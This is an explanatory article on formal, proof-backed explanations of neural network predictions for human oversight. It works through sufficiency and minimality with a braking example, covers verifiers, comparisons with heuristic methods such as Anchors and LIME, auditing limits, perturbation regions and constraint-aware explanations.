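# Are Formal Explanations of Neural Network Predictions Useful for Safety-Critical Oversight, and How Small Should They Be?

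## What is a formal explanation of a prediction?

A formal explanation of a neural network's prediction is a set of input features that is enough to determine the prediction, together with a proof that it is. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training program adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. A classifier is a network whose output is one of a fixed list of labels, such as "brake" or "do not brake". Its features are the separate items of the input, such as the readings of three sensors, the 784 pixels of a small image, or the words of a film review. If the features in the explanation keep their original values, the label stays the same when the other features change in any way the proof covers.

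Most explanation methods in use don't offer a guarantee this strong. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the given input. SHAP divides credit among the features using a rule from game theory. Anchors uses sampling to look for a small set of features that, when fixed, nearly always keeps the label the same. These explanations are heuristic, meaning that they have no proof of sufficiency. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) states the objection raised by proponents of formal explanations, that nobody can fully trust heuristic ones.

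Formal explanations matter most to overseers, the people or bodies who are accountable for a model's predictions, often without having built the model. Overseers have three jobs, and each requires something different from an explanation.

One job is to accept or reject a single decision while the system is running. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, describes this job fairly closely. Under this rule, the person overseeing a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse it. The aim, quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The rule mentions interpretation tools in general but does not require proof. The Act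 already applies in part, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, states that it will take full effect in 2028.

Another job is to audit a model before anyone uses it. An auditor looks across many predictions for signs that the model relies on something it should not. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a hypothetical skin-diagnosis model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions, even though patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. That explanation is wrong and hides the bias the auditor is looking for. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for this kind of problem. The auditor names the words that should not matter, such as the director's name in a film review, and checks whether any sufficient explanation leaves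 them out. If none does, the decision depends on them.

The remaining job is to investigate an incident, where the overseer has one past input, one bad outcome and usually more time. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) refers to this job when it calls "why?" questions central to assigning blame and responsibility.

### Sufficient, minimal, minimum

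Write x for the input, with features numbered 1 to n, and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. Write R for the perturbation region, the set of changed inputs over which the proof has to hold. Often R contains every input within some distance ε of x, where the analyst picks ε. Let S be a set of features. Then S is a sufficient explanation of the prediction when

f(z) = f(x) for every z in R with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

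A counterexample is an input z that agrees with x on S, lies in R and gets a different label. S is sufficient exactly when it has no counterexample, which is also how *FAME* (2026) defines it. For networks that output a number instead of a label, Wu and colleagues replace "the same label" with "within δ of the original output", for some tolerance δ.

The whole input always passes this test, because the prediction cannot change when every feature is fixed. This is why the size of an explanation matters. Size is the number of features in the explanation, written |S|, and there are two ways to require that it be small.

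S is minimal when it is sufficient and, for every i in S, the set S without i is not sufficient.

S is minimum when it is sufficient and |S| ≤ |T| for every sufficient explanation T.

Every minimum explanation is minimal, but the reverse is not always true. An explanation is minimal if no feature can be removed from it without invalidating it, but a different set might explain the same prediction with fewer features. One prediction can have many minimal explanations; *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates two for a single output.

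A sufficient set of features is "minimal" if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Removing two together would then also make it insufficient, because fixing more features can only rule out counterexamples. If the set remained sufficient after losing two features, it would also have been sufficient after losing just one.

Papers use different terms for these explanations. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, call minimal explanations "subset-minimal" and minimum ones "cardinally-minimal". Other papers use "abductive explanations", "PI-explanations" or "sufficient reasons", and Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, point out that all three mean minimal explanations as defined above. "Optimal" has more than one meaning. La Malfa and colleagues use it for the explanation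 whose words have the lowest total weight, which is the minimum one if all words are weighted equally, while Wu and colleagues use it for any minimal explanation.

### A braking decision, worked in full

Suppose a vehicle brakes when

3 × lidar + 2 × camera + 1 × radar > 2.5,

where each reading lies between 0 (nothing ahead) and 1 (certainly an obstacle). On this occasion all three sensors read 1. The score is 6 and the vehicle brakes. Why?

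This neural network is a single unit with a threshold, small enough that we can work out a complete answer by hand. We take the perturbation region to be the entire input space, so any reading outside the explanation is free to take any value from 0 to 1. All the weights are positive, so the worst case is that every free reading drops to 0. We therefore need to compute only one sum to check each explanation.

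| Readings held at 1 | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| radar | 1 | no |
| camera | 2 | no |
| lidar | 3 | yes; minimal and minimum |
| camera, radar | 3 | yes; minimal |
| lidar, radar | 4 | yes |
| lidar, camera | 5 | yes |
| all three | 6 | yes |

Five of the eight sets are sufficient. Three of those five contain a feature they don't need. For instance, {lidar, camera} is still sufficient without the camera. The other two, {lidar} and {camera, radar}, are minimal. {camera, radar} is minimal because the camera alone guarantees a score of only 2 and the radar alone only 1, both below the required 2.5. {lidar} is minimal because the score can fall to 0 when no feature is fixed. Only {lidar} is minimum, because it has one feature and {camera, radar} has two.

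The explanations {lidar} and {camera, radar} are both true. The lidar reading was enough to make the vehicle brake whatever the camera and radar had read, and the camera and radar readings together were enough whatever the lidar had read. A feature is called necessary if it belongs to every minimal explanation. This prediction has no necessary feature, because these two minimal explanations have no reading in common.

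### What the verifier does

With three positive weights, the worst case is obvious. In a network with thousands of units it isn't, and the permitted inputs can't be tested one by one because there are infinitely many. A verifier does this check instead. It is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

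One common technique is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a toy network with three inputs. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it predicts class 2. To test whether fixing the second and third features at 1 is enough to guarantee that prediction, the technique lets the first feature take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that weights the three inputs by 2, 2 and 1 then receives a value between 3 and 5. Continuing the same arithmetic to the output layer gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, which proves that the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first feature from 0 to 1.

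Ranges computed this way can be wider than the true ranges, so an overlap between them is inconclusive. There may be a counterexample, or the computed ranges may just be too wide. A complete verifier keeps searching until it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, did this by rewriting the network as a system of linear constraints and giving it to a general-purpose solver. The system includes a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit that records whether the unit is switched on. An incomplete verifier stops early and returns "Unknown".

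### The deletion algorithm

A verifier checks a proposed set of features. To find a minimal set, nearly all of this work uses some version of one simple procedure. It starts with every feature in the explanation and removes them one at a time, and each time the verifier tries to prove that the remaining features are still sufficient. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays out permanently. If it fails, the feature goes back in. The procedure stops after one pass.

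For the braking decision, the procedure first drops lidar. The camera and radar still guarantee a score of 3, so the proof succeeds and lidar stays out. The procedure then drops the camera. Radar alone guarantees only 1, and the verifier returns a counterexample with lidar 0, camera 0 and radar 1, where the system does not brake, so the procedure restores the camera. Finally, it drops the radar. The camera alone guarantees only 2, and the verifier returns a counterexample with lidar 0, camera 1 and radar 0, so the procedure restores the radar. The final explanation is {camera, radar}.

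Now we run the procedure again, starting with radar. Lidar and camera together guarantee a score of at least 5, so we drop radar. Lidar alone guarantees at least 3, so we drop the camera too. Without lidar, the score can fall to 0, so we keep it. The procedure ends with {lidar}.

A single pass is enough because the program never has to reconsider a feature it has kept. When it puts a feature back, it has found a counterexample showing that the feature is needed. Later steps can only free more features, so the counterexample is still a permitted input and remains valid.

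Refaeli and colleagues note that the result can depend strongly on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. Of the six possible orders for three sensors, the two that begin with lidar end at the pair, and the other four end at lidar alone. The algorithm therefore guarantees a minimal explanation but not a minimum one. Wu and colleagues try the features to which the network is least sensitive first. Here that order would be radar, camera, lidar, which gives the shorter explanation. This is a good rule of thumb, but guaranteeing a minimum explanation needs far more computation.

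If the verifier returns "Unknown" for a feature, the proof counts as failed and the feature stays in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, which is what matters for safety, but it may include features it does not need. On handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues got explanations averaging 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an incomplete one. An overseer cannot tell from a large explanation's size alone whether the network depended on all those pixels or the verifier returned "Unknown" for some of them.

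The counterexamples are also useful themselves, especially to someone investigating an incident. The two found in the first run changed {lidar, camera} and {lidar, radar}. Ignatiev and colleagues call such a set a contrastive explanation if changing all its features can flip the prediction but changing only some of them cannot. It answers "why not?", while a sufficient explanation answers "why?". They proved in 2020 that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The two sets above are the only contrastive explanations in the braking case, so the minimal sufficient explanations are {lidar} and {camera, radar}. An investigator can also conclude from the contrastive explanations that, for this vehicle not to brake, the lidar would have had to fail along with either the camera or the radar.

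### From admissions to aircraft

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates the field to 2018 and 2019, though the link between explanation and this kind of logical reasoning is decades older. The 2018 paper, by Shih and colleagues, studied Bayesian network classifiers rather than neural networks. These classifiers combine the probabilities attached to each feature. Shih and colleagues converted each one into a decision diagram, a branching chart that gives exactly the same yes-or-no answers. A program can read off all the minimal explanations from the chart.

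Their running example is a university that considers four things: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and the grade average. An applicant with all four in their favour is admitted, and the decision has three minimal explanations, each sufficient for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a good exam; or a first application, a good exam and good grades. Another applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but has a poor exam result and poor grades. The classifier rejects them, and the only minimal explanation is the exam together with the grades, which is a good answer to why they were turned down.

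Charts of this sort can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the method was specific to one family of classifier. In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues replaced the chart with an approach that needs only a model that can be written as constraints and a solver that can check what follows from them. This made it possible to explain neural networks, though the ones they tested were very small, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, a minimal explanation contained 60.5 per cent of the features on average. On images of handwritten digits, where the network had only to tell one digit from another, it contained about 500 of the 784 pixels, or 64 per cent.

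With the digit images, the program tried to delete pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it tended to clear the top of the picture and leave a mass of pixels at the bottom. The three researchers conceded that these explanations were logically correct but gave no reasonable hint of why an image was, for example, a 3. The explanations looked more sensible when the researchers deleted pixels from the edges inward, although the network and images were the same and the proofs were equally good.

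They also borrowed Shih and colleagues' example of a Republican congressman with a record of 16 votes. For the Bayesian classifier, the shortest explanation of the label "Republican" took nine votes. For four separately trained neural networks, it took three to five. The 2018 paper suggests that neural networks may generalise better. A more cautious reading is that a formal explanation describes the model rather than the congressman, since the explanation for the same voting record differs from network to network.

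All of this early work let the free features take any value, which makes sufficiency too hard to achieve for larger inputs. A language model represents each word as a point in a continuous, high-dimensional space. If the words outside the explanation can move anywhere in that space, some combination nearly always flips the label, so the only sufficient explanation is the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore allowed each free word to move only within a small ball around its original position, or within a box around its nearest neighbours in meaning. Even the ball could be too large. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was already the entire review at a radius of ε = 0.1.

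Wu and colleagues applied the limited version to images, where ε limits how far the brightness of each free pixel may shift. They tried it on a network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network takes a greyscale picture of 27 by 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. With shifts of up to 5 per cent, the explanations included the painted lines, as one would hope. They also included a patch at the bottom of the picture that had no line in some frames, because the absence of a line there also gave the network information about position.

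A year later, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) generalized the connection in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*. Many researchers were already building tools to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the label changes. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that such a tool can serve as the verifier in the deletion algorithm if it can hold chosen features fixed, so every improvement in those tools also improves formal explanation. Refaeli and colleagues use the distance-limited definition in November 2026. It makes the proofs feasible but limits the guarantee to changes no larger than ε.

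### The claims in dispute

Advocates say the proof is valuable. Marques-Silva writes that most explanation methods come with no guarantee of rigour, which makes their use in high-risk settings "at best problematic". Critics question whether a theorem about every small change to the free pixels covers the failures that occur in practice, though they don't usually deny that the proofs are correct.

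Advocates also hold that smaller explanations are more informative. Refaeli and colleagues treat the minimum explanation as the gold standard, and La Malfa and colleagues prefer short explanations because they can apply to many other inputs and are easier for people to interpret. Bassan and colleagues more cautiously describe the preference for smaller explanations as a common assumption in the literature. That caution is fair, because only experiments can show whether people judge predictions better with a shorter explanation.

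A counterargument is that an explanation can be so small that it misleads. An overseer who sees only the minimum explanation of the braking decision, {lidar}, would naturally conclude that the vehicle braked because of the lidar and would not have braked if the lidar had failed. In fact, it would still have braked based on the camera and the radar.

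## What does proof add that an ordinary explanation lacks?

A proof of sufficiency lets an overseer conclude that no permitted change to features outside the explanation would have altered the prediction. With a heuristic explanation, that conclusion may be false. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates the problem with an invented example. A bank's system rejects Clive's loan application and gives as its reason that he is aged 30 to 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. The same system has just approved his friend Bessie's loan and given the same reason.

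Behind the story is an argument with three premises:

1. An overseer acts on the explanation, and not only on the prediction.
2. An explanation that is not sufficient has a counterexample, which is a permitted input with the same explanation and a different prediction.
3. In high-stakes use, that counterexample may be the case that matters.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that in high-risk situations formal explanation is "the only viable alternative".

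The second premise is true by definition. The first holds whenever the overseer generalises from the explanation. A loan officer who reads Clive's explanation will expect the system to refuse other applicants of his age and income. A doctor who reads that a diagnosis rests on the patient's lesions will assume that skin tone played no part, and Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which that assumption is wrong. An overseer who only files the explanation, or who checks the prediction by other means, loses much less when the explanation is wrong.

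The third premise is the debatable one. Its strength depends on how common counterexamples are and whether the system could ever encounter them.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. A bank could drop the neural network and use a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that trees give needlessly long explanations, and they cite experiments in which often more than 80 per cent of a tree's paths included questions the prediction didn't need. But this objection is only about length, because the answers along a path always settle the prediction and so are already a sufficient explanation.

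### How often heuristic explanations fail

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) measured how often heuristic explanations of boosted trees have counterexamples. Boosted trees are models that add up the scores of many small decision trees. In one example, from a data set of animals, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. In the same data set, a toad has none of these either, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The researchers' program repaired the explanation to use six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

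The researchers then checked explanations of predictions about thousands of people in five data sets on income, lending and crime. Anchors gave an insufficient explanation in 99.7 per cent of cases on German credit records, 99.4 per cent on reoffending by released prisoners, and more than 80 per cent on two others, but only 3 per cent on the fifth, about bad loans. LIME's explanations were insufficient in 24 to 94.1 per cent of cases, depending on the data set. On the German records, Anchors' explanations used 2.2 of the 21 features on average, compared with 9.0 for minimal sufficient explanations, because Anchors left out features needed to guarantee the prediction.

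The program searched all combinations of feature values, including some that no real person has. So for 99.7 per cent of the explanations, someone like Bessie is conceivable but may not be a customer of the bank. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore go too far when they cite the figure as the frequency of situations like Clive's. They list the assumption that every input is possible among the open problems of formal explanation.

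For neural networks, the best-known test is by Bassan and colleagues. They used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They compared their verified explanations with those from Anchors and SIS ("sufficient input subsets"), another heuristic method that looks for a small set of features sufficient for the prediction. Each free pixel could change only very slightly, by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, where they had found the network "not very robust". The table gives the share of sufficient explanations and the average computing time over 100 images.

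| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verified, standard method | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Verified, using simplified copies of the network | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The verified methods score 100 per cent by design, since they only output sets that they have proved sufficient. The heuristic figures are the informative ones, but they may be slightly too low because two of the three networks use smooth activation functions. For these functions the verifier is incomplete, so it can fail to prove that a sufficient explanation is sufficient.

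Computation times matter as much as the percentages. Verifying an explanation of one traffic sign took nearly three hours even with the faster method, which is too slow for anyone supervising a moving vehicle, though an auditor or accident investigator could wait that long. Heuristics aren't always quick either. On MNIST, SIS took more than twice as long as the faster verified method, without providing a proof.

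Bassan and colleagues also measured how much of each explanation lay on the traffic sign itself. The figure was 93.33 per cent for the verified explanations and 60.36 per cent for Anchors. Proof probably does not account for the whole difference, because Anchors selects whole patches of an image while the verified method selects single pixels.

### Is a worst-case test fair?

Anchors never promised to survive every possible change. What it aims for is high precision, which is the share of randomly changed inputs that keep the label while the features in the explanation stay fixed:

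precision(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ].

*MAnchors* (2025) states the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the precision reaches a chosen threshold τ. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates precision from a sample, as *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) explained in an early account of the method. Some researchers treat precision as the right definition of sufficiency. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines "local sufficiency" so that it equals precision for an anchor.

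The braking decision shows that an explanation can be a good anchor without being sufficient. The vehicle brakes when 3 × lidar + 2 × camera + 1 × radar > 2.5. Suppose the camera reading is fixed at 1 and the other two are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The vehicle then fails to brake only if 3 × lidar + radar ≤ 0.5, which happens in one of every 24 draws on average. The explanation {camera} therefore has a precision of 95.8 per cent, enough to qualify as an anchor at a threshold of 95 per cent. It is not sufficient, because the score falls to 2 when lidar and radar both read 0. An accident investigator would want to know about the exceptions, in which the camera registers an obstacle and the other two sensors register little.

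Anchors can therefore meet its own definition and still fail the test that Bassan and colleagues set. The CIFAR-10 result looks especially harsh. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a shift of 0.001 is too small to record. The counterexamples are then inputs that the network could process but a normal image file could not contain.

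However, the developers of Anchors also described it in stronger terms. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes them as saying that, given an anchor, changes to the other feature values "do not matter". An overseer who takes this literally is relying on a worst-case claim, which should be checked with a worst-case test.

Some evidence also suggests that Anchors falls short by its own standard. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) measured average precision, rather than looking for a single counterexample, on both uniformly random inputs and inputs distributed like the data. Anchors did not give explanations that were both precise and short in either setting. That study was promoting a rival method, and it concerned decision trees. Wu and colleagues tested a neural network on an image of a "keep right" sign. They kept the part that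 Anchors had selected and replaced the background, which is the kind of change the original Anchors paper had used to support its near guarantee. The network then classified the image as a "yield" sign with 99.92 per cent confidence. One image can't show how common such failures are, but this failure doesn't depend on invisible changes to pixels.

### Missing proofs and adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva showed that an explanation S fails within distance ε of the original input if and only if there is an adversarial example within ε that leaves every feature in S unchanged. So when a verifier finds a counterexample to an explanation within that distance, it has found an adversarial example.

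They illustrate this with a classifier that takes three numbers. It outputs 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1. Suppose the changes to the three numbers may add up to at most 1. Changing x₁ to 0 or 2 flips the output, so adversarial examples exist. If x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can rise only to 3, and it would have to exceed 4 to flip the output. The set {x₁} is therefore a sufficient explanation, and every adversarial example this close to the input has to change x₁. With no limit on distance, raising x₂ or x₃ far enough would also flip the output, so the only sufficient explanation is all three features.

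Proof is useful when an attacker may try to fool a system. Suppose someone supervising a sign-reading system trusts the label "keep right" as long as the arrow's pixels look normal. If the explanation is insufficient, an attacker can leave the arrow alone and change the label by altering other pixels. A proof that the explanation is sufficient rules out any such attack within the perturbation region.

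Random sampling is a poor defence against an attacker. If 1,000 random changes all leave the label unchanged, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of such changes would flip it. That rules out common failures, but an attacker needs only one rare failure and will search for it.

A missing proof does not always mean that an adversarial example exists, because the verifier may have run out of time. And if a network has no adversarial examples within ε, the smallest sufficient explanation is the empty set, so the overseer learns that the prediction is stable but not which features produced it.

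### Checking explanations from outside

A regulator or a group of rejected applicants may have no access to the model and see only decisions and explanations, which come from a company that may have reasons to make its system look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many cases such outsiders would need to check whether the explanations match the model.

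In this set-up, the auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's label and an explanation. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to agree with the model inside that region. For Anchors on numerical data, the region is a box and the rule is a single label. The auditor must estimate the share of the explanations that are bad, meaning that the rule disagrees with the model on more than a set fraction of the cases in its region.

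To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region. With fewer cases, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations, even when the explanations are as simple as a box with one label. They also found a method that works with roughly 1/λ cases, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

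With many features, the regions are usually tiny. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the explanations are linear rules that apply within a ball around the case. For a case on the outer sphere, any such explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The two researchers think Anchors can be auditable on tables with few columns but not on images. They conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model deserves trust, even with help from a campaigning organisation.

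Formal explanations do no better if the auditor has only samples. They fix features at exact values, and if even one of those features is a continuous measurement, the chance that another random case has exactly the same value is zero.

An auditor who has the network's weights can check a proposed explanation with a single query to a verifier, so they don't need a second case from the region. Ignatiev and colleagues checked explanations from Anchors this way, and the average check on their boosted trees took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds. The theorem doesn't apply to this auditor, because it assumes one who sees only cases, labels and explanations. But if a company keeps its weights secret and announces that it has proved its explanations, the announcement doesn't help the auditor.

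Besides the weights, the auditor needs to know the perturbation region and be sure that the company uses the audited model on its customers. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could use one model for predictions and another for explanations, or change the model after the audit. It adds that many of these problems would remain even if the explanation method were perfectly faithful.

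*ExpProof* uses cryptography to verify explanations while keeping the model's weights secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the customer a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights, which reveals nothing else about them. For neural networks, generating this proof took at most 1.5 minutes, and a customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. But the proof only establishes that the company ran LIME, the explanation method, correctly on the committed model, and LIME's explanation may still be insufficient. An outside auditor would need a similar proof that the explanation is sufficient, which *ExpProof* does not provide.

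When a prediction has several minimal explanations, a company could still publish whichever looks best. A rejected applicant might see an explanation based on income when another, equally valid, includes gender. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore consider it crucial to be able to check whether a feature such as gender appears in any explanation of a decision. They report that this check is tractable for decision trees but much harder for some other kinds of model.

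### When a near guarantee is enough

Most decisions, unlike braking, can tolerate some error. If a website mislabels one film review in a hundred, nobody gets hurt, and doctors rely every day on tests with known error rates, so it is unclear why an explanation should need a proof.

A theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) seems to give a strong reason to want a proof. It shows that for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can represent extremely complicated behaviour, an anchor with perfect precision is informative but an anchor with any lower precision is "fully uninformative". A deep enough tree could put a tiny box around each case the overseer will ever see and give the opposite label inside every box, while keeping the original label almost everywhere else. Imperfect anchors are informative if the tree's depth is limited.

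An anchor's exceptions are less damaging than they sound, because they can occur in exactly the cases the overseer will check. If new cases arrive at random from the distribution used to measure precision, exceptions will occur at the measured rate. An anchor with 99 per cent precision will have about 200 exceptions among 20,000 cases that fit it. An organisation can plan for 200 errors if each is cheap to correct.

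An overseer can't plan for the exceptions to an explanation if the cases change. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that training data may misrepresent the inputs a system meets in use, and that those inputs can drift over time. The rate of exceptions also means little when an attacker chooses the inputs. An accident investigator is dealing with a case that has already happened, and the fact that it went wrong makes it more likely to be one of the exceptions.

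The objection fails for those purposes, and a proof is worth a long wait if the verifier can produce one. But the objection mostly holds for routine decisions, such as those of a clinic that reads thousands of scans from the same machine. The clinic would probably gain more from 99 per cent precision on real scans than from a proof that covers brightness shifts of one hundredth.

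## What does the proof leave out?

A proof of sufficiency covers one network, one input and one perturbation region. An analyst chooses the size of that region, because nothing in the network determines it, and the explanation changes with the choice.

### How far the inputs may move

The vehicle in the braking example brakes when its score, 3 × lidar + 2 × camera + 1 × radar, exceeds 2.5. All three sensors read 1, so the score is 6. So far, readings outside the explanation could take any value from 0 to 1. If each of these readings can instead fall by at most ε, the lowest possible score is 6 minus ε times their total weight.

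| ε | Lowest score, nothing fixed | Radar fixed | Camera fixed | Lidar fixed | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | {radar}, {camera}, {lidar} |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 | {camera}, {lidar} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | {lidar}, {camera, radar} |

The bottom row repeats the earlier result, because a fall of 1 takes a reading to 0. At ε = 0.75, the camera is sufficient without the radar. At ε = 0.5, the vehicle brakes for any readings of the three sensors within the region, so no reading needs to be fixed. The network, input and decision are the same in every row, so the size of an explanation can't be interpreted without its ε.

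Huang and Marques-Silva proved the general rule behind the table. If changing certain features can flip the label within one distance, it can also do so within any larger distance. A set that is sufficient at a large ε is therefore sufficient at every smaller one, so the minimum explanation never shrinks as ε rises. The number of minimal explanations can fall, as it does in the table from three at 0.6 to two at 0.75, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never falls as ε rises.

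The size of the minimum explanation also depends on how distance is measured. If ε = 1 limits each sensor's fall separately, the minimum explanation contains one reading. If it limits the sum of the three falls instead, the worst case is that the lidar drops to 0 and the other two sensors don't move. The score is then 3 and the vehicle still brakes, so the empty set is sufficient.

An overseer's choice of ε determines which faults the proof covers. At ε = 0.75, the proof for {camera} covers fog that weakens the lidar and radar readings by up to three quarters. It doesn't cover a power cut that takes both readings to 0, when the score is 2 and the vehicle doesn't brake. For images, a limit of a few per cent on each pixel's brightness covers mild sensor noise but not a sticker or a hard shadow, which changes some pixels by far more.

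The main argument for a small region is that it makes the proofs feasible, which Marques-Silva describes as a trade-off against the explanation's global validity. With small regions, Huang and Marques-Silva explained predictions of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, at ε = 0.05 and 0.1, whereas earlier work had managed only networks with a few tens of hidden units. But neither value of ε came from an analysis of how inaccurate an aircraft's readings can be. In a footnote, they say that the choice of ε depends on the coverage or degree of robustness that the analyst intends.

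An overseer can partly avoid choosing ε by finding the range of ε over which each explanation holds. In the braking example, the empty set is sufficient for any ε below about 0.58, {radar} below 0.7, {camera} below 0.875, and {lidar} even when the other two readings fall to 0. An investigator who knows that the lidar and radar each lost 80 per cent of their signal can tell from these limits that the camera reading was still enough to make the vehicle brake. On a large network, finding each limit would take several runs of the verifier.

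### Inputs that never occur

Letting the free features take any value avoids the choice of ε, but many of the resulting inputs could never exist. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that including these inputs makes formal explanations longer than necessary. One of their examples uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars. For a husband who works in sales and left education after high school, the only minimal explanation has four features: education, occupation, marital status and relationship. But every husband in the records is married, so fixing the relationship at "husband" also fixes the marital status, and the explanation doesn't need to include it.

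Their program finds such rules automatically. It removes the column the classifier is meant to predict, treats each value of each remaining feature as a new target to predict, and lists short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data. It also reports which rules it used for an explanation, so a person can check any rule they doubt.

Yu and colleagues found that excluding impossible inputs, such as an unmarried husband, may also significantly raise the estimated correctness of heuristic explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Some of the failures that Ignatiev and colleagues found in Anchors' explanations may therefore rest on impossible counterexamples.

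Removing the impossible inputs has a side effect, though. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study the obvious new definition, under which S is sufficient when

f(z) = f(x) for every z that satisfies the constraints and has zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

They prove that every ordinary minimal explanation contains a minimal explanation that takes the constraints into account, so constraints never require a larger explanation. But constraints can also make a set sufficient when it contains a feature the program never uses. The following case has the same structure as one of their abstract examples. A clinic's program approves an X-ray for anyone who is not pregnant and never looks at the patient's sex. For a male patient, the ordinary minimal explanation is {not pregnant}. With the constraint that only women can be pregnant, {male} is also sufficient,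 because no male patient can be pregnant. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would then find sex in a proven explanation, even though the program ignores it.

Cooper and Amgoud's repair uses coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another sufficient explanation covers all the same inputs and some more. {not pregnant} covers every man and every woman who isn't pregnant, while {male} covers only the men, so they discard {male}.

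The coverage rule can remove many explanations. Suppose a classifier has 21 yes-or-no features and copies the last one, and that in every possible input the last feature is "yes" exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. If all 21 are "yes", then any ten of the first twenty form a minimal explanation under the constraint. There are 184,756 such explanations, and they use only features that the classifier ignores. The rule removes all of them and leaves one explanation, the last feature alone.

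This repair makes the computation harder. To test ordinary sufficiency, a verifier looks for one counterexample. To test that no rival has wider coverage, it has to go through the possible rivals and look for a counterexample to each. Earlier work showed that the first test is co-NP-complete. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the second is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher than the first in the polynomial hierarchy. Finding one of their explanations takes at most one of these harder tests per feature.

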